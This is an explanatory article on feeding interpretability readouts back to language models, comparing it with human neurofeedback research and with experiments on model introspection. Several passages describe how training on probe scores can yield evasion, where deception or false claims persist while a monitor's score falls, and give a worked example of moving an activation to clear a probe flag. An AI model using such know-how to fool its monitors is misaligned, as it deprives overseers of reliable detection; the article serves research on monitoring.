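# Showing AI models their own interpretability readouts: uses and risks

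## What does it mean to show a model its own readout?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent. A readout is any score, label or description that researchers compute from a model's activations, such as an estimate of how likely the last sentence is to be false, or a few words about what the model is processing. Mostly people, rather than models, have seen these readouts. Developers monitor them for signs of deception, misuse or other unwanted behaviour.

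Some researchers now give the readout back to the model, either by writing it into the conversation, where the model processes it like any other text, or by using it in training, where it changes the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how the network computes). Neurofeedback is an older counterpart in humans, in which people watch a live signal from their own brain and try to change it. A model's activations sometimes carry information that its answers don't express, for instance that a claim it has just made is shaky. With that information in its context, the model could perhaps correct the claim. But feedback can also change the readout without correcting anything, which leaves developers with a less reliable way to monitor the model.

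### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in several of the experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in this model). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other, a multilayer perceptron, works on one token's vector at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the residual stream as a shared channel between the parts of different layers.

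At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little beyond which token it belongs to. At the top, it is multiplied by a fixed matrix to give a score for every possible next token. Most readouts come from the layers in between, where the information is more interesting. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and unspoken deception, uses probes on six layers between 30 and 90 per cent of the way up.

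### Probes, with a worked example

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in a model's activations. To build one for falsehood, researchers run the model on true and false sentences, save the activations at some layer, and fit the probe to tell the two sets apart. This does not change the model. The simplest common kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each entry of the activation vector, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then converts the sum s to a number between 0 and 1; a sum of zero becomes one half.

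Suppose the activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and bias −0.2. Then

2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) − 0.2 = 0.7

and the logistic function turns 0.7 into about 0.67, or 67 out of 100. If this is a falsehood probe and the developers have set the threshold at 50, it flags the sentence.

A sentence has many tokens and therefore many vectors, which researchers often average before applying a probe. Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring token. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations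 while answering. But probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to show a model its score every turn, since each turn makes the conversation longer.

### How researchers grade a probe

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers contain a false claim. The probe flags 120 answers, and 80 of those contain one. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of real cases that the probe catches, here 80 out of 100. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

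Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If only 10 answers in 1,000 are false, the same probe at the same threshold catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 44 good answers, so precision drops to about 15 per cent. A model that received these flags as warnings would mostly get false alarms.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Only the order counts, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration is the separate requirement that scores match actual frequencies, so that about 67 per cent of the answers that score 67 are false. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, chose their probes mainly by AUC but also checked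 calibration. For a score that appears in the conversation, calibration probably matters at least as much as AUC, because a bare "67" looks like a probability.

### Other kinds of readout

A sparse autoencoder, another small network, breaks an activation down into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and the readout lists the active features and their strengths. The Jacobian lens, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in its 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It covers only single-token words. A natural language autoencoder, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), trains one language model to describe an activation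 in ordinary sentences and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Some of the descriptions contain invented details.

A readout does not have to represent anything a person could name. Ji-An and colleagues used a morality probe and also the directions along which activations vary most. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) uses 42 readouts, most of them built so that a sentence's wording would give little clue to its score.

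### Three routes from readout to model

In-context feedback puts the readout into the conversation without changing the model's weights. The simplest version is in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026). They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence on every turn and to maximise a score, without telling it how they computed the score. After each turn they averaged the activations over the sentence, ran a logistic probe on the average, multiplied the probability by 100, rounded down, and sent back a message of the form "Score: 67". Ji-An and colleagues instead gave the model a series of example sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to which side of a cut-off its activations fell on. Baldelli and colleagues ran every session twice, once with an explanation of how they computed the score and once without. A model shown a number with no stated meaning has to find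 out by trial and error what changes it, whereas a warning that a claim is probably false gives the model something to act on, so results from one set-up may not carry over to the other.

A readout can also serve as the correct answer in training, to teach a model to describe its own internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took features of Llama-3.1-8B that interpretability tools had already described. They inserted a feature's vector into the model's input as if it were a token, asked what kind of text activates it, and trained the model to bring its answers closer to the existing descriptions. The explaining model's weights change during training while the model under study stays fixed, so the trained model is, strictly, learning to describe an earlier version of itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and use "self-explaining"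 in a looser sense.

The third route is training on the readout, or interpretability-in-the-loop training, in which the readout becomes part of the reward or the loss. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a reward function scores each one, and a weight update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward often comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A loss is a number that training minimises.

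Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Checking every claim with a larger model and web search is expensive, so they trained probes to predict the larger model's verdicts and used the probe scores as reward when training Gemma. The probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma from before this training, as it processed text written by the model being trained. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore didn't affect the score, and it could raise its reward only by writing different text. The system also used probe readouts during conversations, separately prompting the model to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct each claim that a probe flagged.

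### A corrected state or a changed reading

Suppose feedback pushes down the score of 67 for the earlier activation, (2, −1, 0.5). For example, subtracting the probe's weights from the activation gives (1.2, −1.4, 1.1), which lowers the sum to −0.46 and the score to about 39, so the flag disappears. But a second readout, along the direction (0.4, −0.8, 0) with no bias, is 1.6 both before and after the change. The two directions are perpendicular, so moving the activation along one doesn't change the readout along the other. If the later layers use the second direction to produce the false claim, the model will still make that claim.

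The activation (0.55, −0.25, 1) has exactly the same probe score, about 39, but its second readout is lower, at 0.42. Someone who saw only the probe score could not tell the two cases apart.

Feedback has produced a corrected state when what the readout represents has changed, for example because the model has withdrawn a false claim or no longer tries to deceive. If only the score has changed, feedback has produced a merely changed reading. Researchers call it evasion or obfuscation when the unwanted behaviour continues but the readout stops detecting it. The model need not intend this, since training can favour evasion just by rewarding low scores. Drift is a change in a readout's level or accuracy that nobody aimed for, caused for example by a longer conversation or further training on something else.

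A falling score also doesn't show that the model has used knowledge of its own activations. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish three explanations. The model may pick its sentences from the pattern in earlier scores, which anyone with the transcript could do. It may pick them using privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that isn't available from the text alone. Or it may change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. Any of the three could accompany a real correction or just a changed reading.

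Goodhart's law is the general reason to expect trouble. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a car dealer pays staff by the number of cars sold, they may sell at a loss. A falsehood probe gets its weights from text in which false sentences tended to have high sums, but that correlation may not hold once something pushes the sum down. In the three-number example, a step directly against the weights lowers the sum more than any other step of the same length, and it changes nothing perpendicular to them.

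Real networks have less freedom than this arithmetic suggests. A model cannot set its activations entry by entry, and a training update that shifts one direction will often shift others. Some readouts also track directions that the later layers use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which the company's model, Claude, completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Changing a readout of that kind means changing what the model does. A probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations. The probe can be very accurate even if the direction it reads plays no part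 in the behaviour its developers care about.

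## What has neurofeedback taught about people?

In the 1960s, researchers began giving animals live feedback from their own neurons. People have since received feedback from whole brain regions, patterns of activity within a region, and single cells. This research is the closest precedent for the language-model experiments. It shows which signals a subject can learn to change and, mostly through clinical trials, whether changing them helps the person.

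### Single neurons in monkeys and patients

Neurons fire brief electrical pulses, and a neuron's firing rate is its number of pulses per second. In 1969 the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz showed that monkeys could learn to control individual neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, as *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* (2024) recounts. He used operant conditioning, in which a reward follows the behaviour the experimenter wants more of, in this case the firing of one cell. The review *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* reports that the monkey received food and heard clicks as feedback, with periods of neither for comparison. As *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* describes, monkeys also learned to raise the rate of one neuron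 while lowering that of another recorded through the same electrode, whereas general excitement would probably have raised both.

Doctors rarely put such fine electrodes into a human brain, but they sometimes do so in people with epilepsy to find where the seizures start. Patel, Katz and colleagues worked with 11 such patients in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* (2021). For each session they picked one neuron in the hippocampus, the amygdala or another area outside the motor system, and tied its firing rate to the height of a red square on a screen. The patient had to hold the square above a line for half a second. Patel and colleagues gave no advice on how to do this, whereas some earlier human experiments had relied on people thinking of a concept that researchers already knew would make the neuron fire.

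In 10 of the 17 sessions, across seven patients, the chosen neuron's firing rate rose significantly as the trials went on. It also became less correlated with its neighbours, which suggests fairly specific control. In the other seven sessions, the chosen neuron showed no clear change and its neighbours fired somewhat more. Two patients learned in one session and failed in another, so differences between patients don't fully explain the results.

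Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A trial ended only when the firing rate was high enough, so a chance burst would eventually end it. Patel and colleagues cite the sharp fall in firing right after each success as evidence against chance, but if a trial stops at a peak, lower firing will tend to follow anyway. The time patients took to succeed is better evidence. The researchers raised the threshold as patients improved, so they separately analyzed runs of at least 20 trials with a fixed threshold. In those runs, the time to success fell in the learning sessions but not in the others.

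### How existing activity patterns limit learning

Neurons in a network don't vary independently. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate because they receive the same input. On a graph with one axis for each neuron, their activity always lies on the line where the two rates are equal. A subject can move a cursor controlled by the sum of the rates, but not one controlled by their difference, which stays at zero unless something in the network changes.

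Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested a less extreme version of this in two monkeys. They recorded activity from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex and converted it into the speed and direction of a cursor, which the monkey had to steer to one of eight targets. Each day they started with a mapping from activity to cursor movement that the monkey found easy. They also found the ten dimensions that captured most of how the signals rose and fell together, and called this ten-dimensional space the intrinsic manifold.

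Then they changed the mapping without warning. Some new mappings still based the cursor's movement on activity inside the manifold, so the monkey could regain control by producing familiar patterns for different targets. Others depended partly on activity outside it, so the monkey had to make its neurons vary together in new ways to use them well.

The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. They regained good control with the inside mappings (42 sessions) and mostly stayed impaired with the outside ones (54 sessions). When the original mapping came back, they briefly did worse after an inside mapping, a usual sign of learning, but not after an outside one. Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of mapping for initial difficulty, distance from the original mapping, and how much each neuron's tuning would have to change, and none of these explained the difference.

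The limit applies to learning over hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might let an animal learn a mapping outside the manifold, perhaps by expanding or turning the manifold.

*Learning by neural reassociation* (Golub, Sadtler and colleagues, 2018) examined how monkeys' neural activity changes when they learn a new mapping from that activity to cursor movement. According to the Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018), their repertoire of activity patterns stayed largely the same, which best fits the explanation that they attached old patterns to different intentions. For example, activity a monkey once produced to move the cursor left might now move it up. The result fits less well with the monkeys producing new patterns better suited to the mapping, or strengthening the most useful old ones. Other patterns would have given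 the monkeys better control of the cursor, but they didn't find them in the time they had.

This is a little hard to reconcile with Fetz's results in monkeys. Sakellaridi and colleagues (2019) describe two rival accounts of such learning, one in which neurons acquire entirely new patterns of activity and one in which the subject works through variables that the network already has. The two accounts are partly compatible. In the two-neuron example, a subject can raise one neuron's rate as long as the other rises with it. The monkeys that changed the activity of two cells in opposite directions need a different explanation, though they could have done this within the network's existing variables if the cells already varied somewhat independently.

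The same geometry applies to a probe. A readout may be easier to move when the network's usual patterns already vary a lot along it, regardless of how accurately the readout detects its concept.

### Decoded neurofeedback, step by step

Most human neurofeedback measures the brain from outside the skull, using either electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical rhythms through the scalp, or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. fMRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Ordinary fMRI neurofeedback shows people the overall activity of a region. Decoded neurofeedback instead shows them the output of a classifier that detects a particular pattern across the voxels. The classifier, or decoder, works much like a linear probe, with voxels in place of the entries of an activation vector.

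In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues used the method to test whether the early visual areas of an adult brain can still learn. The experiment had ten participants and four stages.

1. On the first day, the participants tried to tell apart striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees, with varying amounts of visual noise.
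2. They then looked at the patches in the scanner while the researchers recorded activity in V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process vision. With these recordings the researchers fitted a decoder for each person that gave the probability of each tilt.
3. The researchers picked one tilt at random as that person's target. For five days (four people) or ten days (six people), the participants returned to the scanner and saw no patches at all. On each trial they tried to "somehow regulate" activity at the back of the brain. A green disc then appeared, and the higher the decoder's probability for the target tilt, the larger the disc. Bigger discs earned more money. Nobody told the participants what the size meant.
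4. On the last day, they repeated the test from the first.

Later experiments showed a fixed image on the screen during each attempt. Aoki and colleagues' set-up for language models has the same structure, with a repeated sentence replacing the image and a number replacing the disc.

The decoder's output for the target was around chance at the start of training and rose above chance within the first day. In the final test, participants were better at recognising their target tilt, though the improvement was clear at only one of the four noise levels. They had not improved at the other two tilts. Participants whose brains had produced the target pattern more, summed over all trials, gained more sensitivity (a correlation of 0.87). They did no better than chance when asked afterwards to guess which tilt they had trained on.

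Shibata and colleagues had no sham group. Six other people took only the two tests and did not improve, which rules out practice on the test as the explanation, but not the expectation of improving. The two untrained tilts are a better control, because the participants didn't know which of the three tilts was being trained, so expectation could hardly have favoured it. The researchers also checked whether the learning might have happened elsewhere in the brain. Activity in each of the higher areas they examined accounted for less than 5 per cent of the trial-to-trial variation in the target signal.

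Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016) used the procedure on fear in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*. They showed 17 healthy people red and green gratings, each sometimes followed by an uncomfortable electric shock, until both colours slightly raised the participants' skin conductance, a common measure of fear that rises with sweating. Then, for three days, the participants looked at grey gratings and tried to enlarge a disc to earn money. The disc was larger when activity in V1 and V2 more closely resembled the pattern for one of the two colours.

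Participants produced that pattern only slightly more than chance would predict. The decoder's average probability was 50.2 per cent on the first day, 58.9 on the second and 57.2 on the third, against a chance level of 50. The next day the researchers gave a few unannounced shocks to revive the fear and showed the colours again. Skin conductance rose less for the trained colour than for the other (p = 0.018), and so did activity in the amygdala, a region with a large role in fear (p = 0.042). The effect was about as large as that of conventional extinction, in which people see the frightening thing repeatedly without coming to harm. Here the participants hadn't had to see the colour during training. They reported no fear while training, and they couldn't reliably say which colour had been the target.

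In this experiment, participants learned to produce the brain activity pattern for a frightening colour more often. Because producing it earned them money, the colour became less frightening. Someone who saw only the decoder's output would have known that activity linked to a feared object was increasing, but not that the fear was decreasing.

### Confidence without accuracy

People usually feel surer when they are right. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, trained the brain pattern that goes with confidence and tested whether accuracy changed too. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, said whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted decoders for high and low confidence to activity in frontal and parietal regions. Ten people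 went on to neurofeedback. The researchers had dropped those whose confidence they couldn't decode well enough, so the results describe only people in whom the readout worked.

Each person had two days of training towards high confidence and two towards low, at least a week apart and in varying order. They weren't told which was which and couldn't guess it afterwards. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of the 20 training blocks. Cortese and colleagues estimate that upward training in the first week raised the average confidence rating by 0.37 points, and that downward training lowered it by about a third as much. They estimate that either kind of training had only about a fifth of the effect in the second week that it would have had in the first. The evidence for the downward change is thin, since it partly depends on scaling up the second week's small changes to correct for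 this weaker effect. Accuracy stayed the same throughout.

Training the same people in both directions controlled for some of the same effects as a sham group would. General enthusiasm for the experiment might raise confidence, but it wouldn't raise it in one block and lower it in the other. Payments were also similar, averaging 1,550 yen for the low-confidence blocks and 1,470 yen for the high-confidence blocks.

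Upward training raised participants' confidence mostly on wrong answers. They also scored lower afterward on meta-d′, which measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether someone tends to rate high or low. Their ratings therefore became less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

Cortese and colleagues think it will be difficult to determine experimentally whether the training changed confidence itself or only how people reported it. The drop in meta-d′ is evidence against a simple shift towards higher ratings. They also propose testing how people combine the dots with other cues. People tend to give more weight to cues they find reliable, so if the training changed their confidence itself, it should also change how much weight they give the dots.

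Either way, the brain pattern and the ratings both changed, so the training affected more than the decoder's output. But the participants judged the dots no better than before. Feedback can therefore change a real internal state that a readout tracks without improving the subject's performance. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a language model's internal sign of certainty could end up with a model that was more certain of its mistakes.

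Other experiments have produced equally narrow changes. *Neurofeedback*, a 2024 paper on the technique's potential for abuse, describes one in which training made some people like certain faces more and made others like them less. Their feelings about other faces stayed the same. This precision makes the method attractive for treatment, but the paper warns that someone could use it to change people in ways they haven't chosen.

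### Sham feedback and depression

Patients in a neurofeedback trial can improve for reasons other than the feedback. Staff spend hours with them, they practise a mental exercise, and they have reason to expect that an expensive machine will help. People also tend to enrol when they feel bad, and some would have improved anyway. All of this also applies to patients given sham feedback, but their display is not linked to the brain activity that the treatment targets. If the group with real feedback does better than the sham group, the link probably matters.

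The simplest sham is a replay of someone else's recording, but the patient may notice that nothing they do affects the display and lose interest. Zotev, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Regulation of Amygdala Activation Using Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback*, had healthy people try to raise a signal by thinking of happy memories. The experimental group saw activity from the left amygdala, while the control group saw activity from part of the intraparietal sulcus, a region near the top and back of the brain. The control display therefore still responded to the person's own brain. This comparison tests whether the choice of region matters, but it provides less evidence about whether feedback in general has an effect.

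Young, Siegle and colleagues (2017) tested this design in patients in *Randomized Clinical Trial of Real-Time fMRI Amygdala Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder*. In people with depression, the amygdala responds weakly to positive things, including happy memories, and the researchers wanted to find out whether strengthening this response would help. They randomly assigned 36 unmedicated adults to two sessions of feedback from either the amygdala (19 people) or a parietal region (17 people). Neither the patients nor the staff assessing them knew who was in which group.

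Training with amygdala feedback significantly reduced depressive symptoms, and the patients recalled a larger share of specific memories on a test, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Hot Publication* (2017). Psychiatric News (2017) reported that symptoms were lower one week after the intervention. The control group also recalled happy memories in a scanner, so the trial is decent evidence that the feedback itself contributed. But the trial was small and short. A commentary, *Amygdala-Guided Neurofeedback for Major Depression*, notes that follow-up ended after two weeks and that it would be useful to know whether the change in the amygdala lasts and accompanies recovery.

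### Blinded trials in ADHD

Neurofeedback has a much longer record in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), mostly with EEG. A common protocol rewards a child for reducing slow theta waves and increasing faster beta waves, which lowers the ratio of theta to beta. The review *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* (2026) reports that in some trials a subset of participants lower their ratio and also do better on measures of attention.

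Parents often rate their child's symptoms, and they may know which treatment the child received. Meta-analyses pool the results of many trials, and some count only ratings from people who probably didn't know the treatment. *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* reports that the improvement is much smaller in those ratings and no longer statistically significant. Neurofeedback may still have a small benefit, or a larger one in some children, but much of what parents noticed may have come from expectation, attention from a therapist, or the child's own effort.

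A lower theta/beta ratio doesn't settle the question either. Children who start with a high ratio don't reliably respond better than others, and the review concludes that the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for the treatment to work. The ratio seems to correlate with attention problems in some children rather than cause them. If so, training would change the ratio without reducing the attention problems.

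Defenders of neurofeedback argue, among other things, that trial averages include people who do not respond to the training. Estimates of the share of participants who respond range from about 40 to 70 per cent, and if the rest never learn to control the signal, a trial's average will understate the benefit to those who do. But researchers often identify responders after the fact. Some children in a sham group will also improve, and the same reasoning would make them responders to sham. To support the argument, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as learning the signal, and then show that children who meet that standard improve more than comparable children who had sham feedback.

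Another reply is that trials have used the wrong protocols. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback*, argue that standard protocols often overlook how much EEG differs between individuals, which could make them less effective. They designed a protocol that adapts to each child's brain rhythms from session to session, and compared it with sham feedback in 48 children over eight one-hour sessions. This is the right way to test the objection, because it puts the improved protocol through the same kind of test as the standard one.

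Another reasonable worry is that a short course of training might end before people have properly begun to learn. In Shibata and colleagues' experiment, people who trained for ten days gained more than those who trained for five, and Koizumi and colleagues saw no control of the signal on the first day. But a longer course also gives people more time with a therapist and more hope for the result, so a longer trial needs an equally long sham treatment.

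These replies are reasons to run better trials, but none of them makes the positive results that depend on unblinded ratings reliable, and the matter is still disputed. The review *From Aberrant Brainwaves to Altered Plasticity* (2025) says it is uncertain whether neurofeedback counts as an evidence-based treatment for ADHD, even after several decades of use, and notes that many of the newer studies are double-blind with a sham group.

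### Synapses, weights and a single conversation

The effects of neurofeedback last after the training ends. Cortese and colleagues estimate that about 83 per cent of the first week's change in confidence was still there a week later. Learning that lasts this long must physically change the brain, and neuroscientists generally look for that change in the synapses, the connections between neurons. The strengths of synapses are roughly equivalent to the weights in an artificial network.

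In-context feedback leaves no such trace, and earlier scores have no influence on a new conversation that doesn't include them. Spending five days in a scanner and being paid for larger discs is more like training a model on a readout, which also changes the network itself. So results from human neurofeedback are better evidence about that kind of training than about showing a model its score.

The match isn't perfect, because some of the learning was fast. Shibata and colleagues' participants had some control within a day, and the monkeys adapted to inside mappings within a few hundred trials. This kind of learning may not need new connections in the area being recorded. *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* (2022) compares two possibilities in a simulated motor cortex that has to learn new pairings of cues and movements. Changing the connections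 inside the network altered how its neurons varied together. Reassigning the incoming signals to different targets changed the activity about as much but left the way the neurons varied together unchanged, much like the reuse of old patterns that Golub and colleagues found in monkeys. A model that reads its score and tries a different approach on the next turn is also sending new input through a fixed network. But a monkey's brain still has to store the new assignment somewhere, whereas the model has it in the conversation.

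The limits that Sadtler and colleagues found probably have a counterpart in models. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reports that simulated networks also make larger errors with outside mappings than with inside ones, so the effect isn't limited to living tissue. A language model with fixed weights can reach only the activations that some text will produce in it. This set is very large, and feedback within a conversation can't enlarge it, but weight updates can. Training can therefore lower a probe's score in more ways than such feedback can, including ways that leave the unwanted behaviour intact.

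In neurofeedback, people have changed a signal without knowing what it stood for, and their answers about it afterwards were no better than chance. So a model may have changed its score even if it can't say how, and a fluent explanation from a model that did change its score proves little about how it did so.

Experiments on models have some advantages over neurofeedback experiments on people. An fMRI decoder works from blood flow, which lags neural activity by several seconds, and Koizumi and colleagues' decoder told the two colours apart only 72 per cent of the time. With an open model, researchers can record every activation exactly. They can also restart the same model from the same point, once with its real scores and once with scores from another run, which no one can do with a patient. They still need the sham run, because a model told to raise a score may change its text whether or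 not the scores mean anything. However many conversations researchers run with one model, they are still studying one subject, while a neurofeedback study of ten people includes ten different brains.

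## Can a model report what its readout will say?

Showing a model that its falsehood probe gives 67 adds little if the model can already predict that score. How useful a readout is to a model therefore depends on how much of its internal state the model can already describe.

A model can often predict its readout from the text alone, so a correct prediction doesn't show that it is drawing on its internal state. A model that has just written that the Earth is flat can guess that a falsehood probe will score the sentence high, and so can anyone who reads it. The usual test gives the same text to an outsider, such as another model. The first model has privileged access to its state if it predicts that state better than the outsider can. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* defines the comparison more strictly. Both models get the same resources for training and for answering,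 and the outsider also sees the first model's inputs and outputs. Otherwise a model could beat the outsider by running itself several times and reporting what happened, which the outsider could do equally well with the same resources. The outsider should also be about as capable as the model, as Baldelli and colleagues require in their experiments, since almost any model would look introspective next to a much weaker one.

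Models' unaided accounts of their own workings are unreliable. Ji-An and colleagues cite two arithmetic examples from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down, it correctly described the steps it had taken. When they asked it to add 36 and 59, it got the right answer by using several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, but its explanation described steps it hadn't used.

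### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An and colleagues designed a task to measure this ability. They took short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour and labelled each one 0 or 1 based on the model's activations along a chosen direction. The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one. Only the examples indicated which direction the labels came from.

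One of the directions came from the morality probe. The others were principal components, the directions of greatest variation, most of which have no clear meaning.

Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the morality labels fastest and predicted them best. Among the principal components, it did better on those that explain more of the variation. But it performed well below an ideal observer, a theoretical upper limit. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can report on only a small part of its activation space.

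This doesn't show privileged access, because morality is visible in the text and any capable reader could learn from the examples that immoral sentences tend to share a label. Aoki and colleagues make this objection to Ji-An and colleagues' control tasks, in which the model has to produce a given label instead of predicting one, but it applies to prediction too. Even a direction without a name may track something a reader can see, such as a sentence's length or topic. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. Researchers could test for privileged access by giving the same labelled sentences to a different model and checking whether Llama predicts its own labels better than the other model predicts them.

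### Injecting a concept

Another approach is to change the model's internal state without changing the text, so that someone who sees only the text can't detect the change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a word's vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer.

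Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The influence can't run through text the model has already written, as it would if the model wrote a few odd sentences about bread and then inferred that something was pushing it towards bread. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting it. If an injection simply makes the word "love" more likely, the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" and be right without having first represented that it was thinking about love. Lindsey doesn't test this last condition directly, but asking whether there is an injected thought, and not just what the model is thinking about, makes it harder for the model to answer correctly without meeting the condition.

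Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 claimed a detection and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way up. Without an injection, the production models never claimed a detection in 100 trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then led to a claimed detection in only 9 trials out of 100. Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, models often claimed detections without an injection. In the successful trials, the model claimed a detection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have worked out from its own text that there was an injection.

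In a further experiment, without asking the model to look for anything, Lindsey forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and on the next turn asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector injected before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced reply didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier activations, which the transcript doesn't show. The made-up reasons are a problem for anyone who relies on such reports. Lindsey could check whether the model had detected an injection and named the right concept, but not the other details it gave.

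### Detection without identification

Injecting a vector may disturb all of a model's answers, including its answer about injected thoughts. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that injection didn't make the model say yes more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that repeats the experiment on 14 open models, argues that this check can miss the problem.

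A model gives YES and NO each a score, called a logit, and the logistic function turns the YES score minus the NO score into the probability of a yes. Suppose this difference is −10 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −2 for the detection question, and an injection halves both. The chance of a yes rises from 0.005 to 0.7 per cent for the Earth question, which would hardly ever show in the answers, and from 12 to 27 per cent for the detection question. Someone counting answers would wrongly conclude that the injection affected only the detection question.

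The post therefore compares the gaps themselves. Averaged over the 14 models, injection moved the gap towards YES about as much on factual questions as on the detection question, but the models differed widely. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap moved much more on the detection question, while in OLMo-7B it moved much more on the factual questions. Across the models, injection tends to shrink the gap, whichever answer the model started out favouring. A shrinking gap can at most leave a model undecided, so it wouldn't explain a model that answers yes most of the time.

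The post also tests models by asking about one concept while injecting another, for example asking whether the model detects a thought about oceans while injecting "masquerades". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when the question named the injected concept. When a model does name the injected concept correctly, the post attributes this to leakage. The vector is still active while the model writes its answer, so the injected word is more likely to appear once the model has claimed to detect something.

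*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reached a less dismissive conclusion after testing two of the largest open models on 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7 per cent. Neither model made a false claim in the few dozen trials without an injection. Both named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9 per cent of answers and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent.

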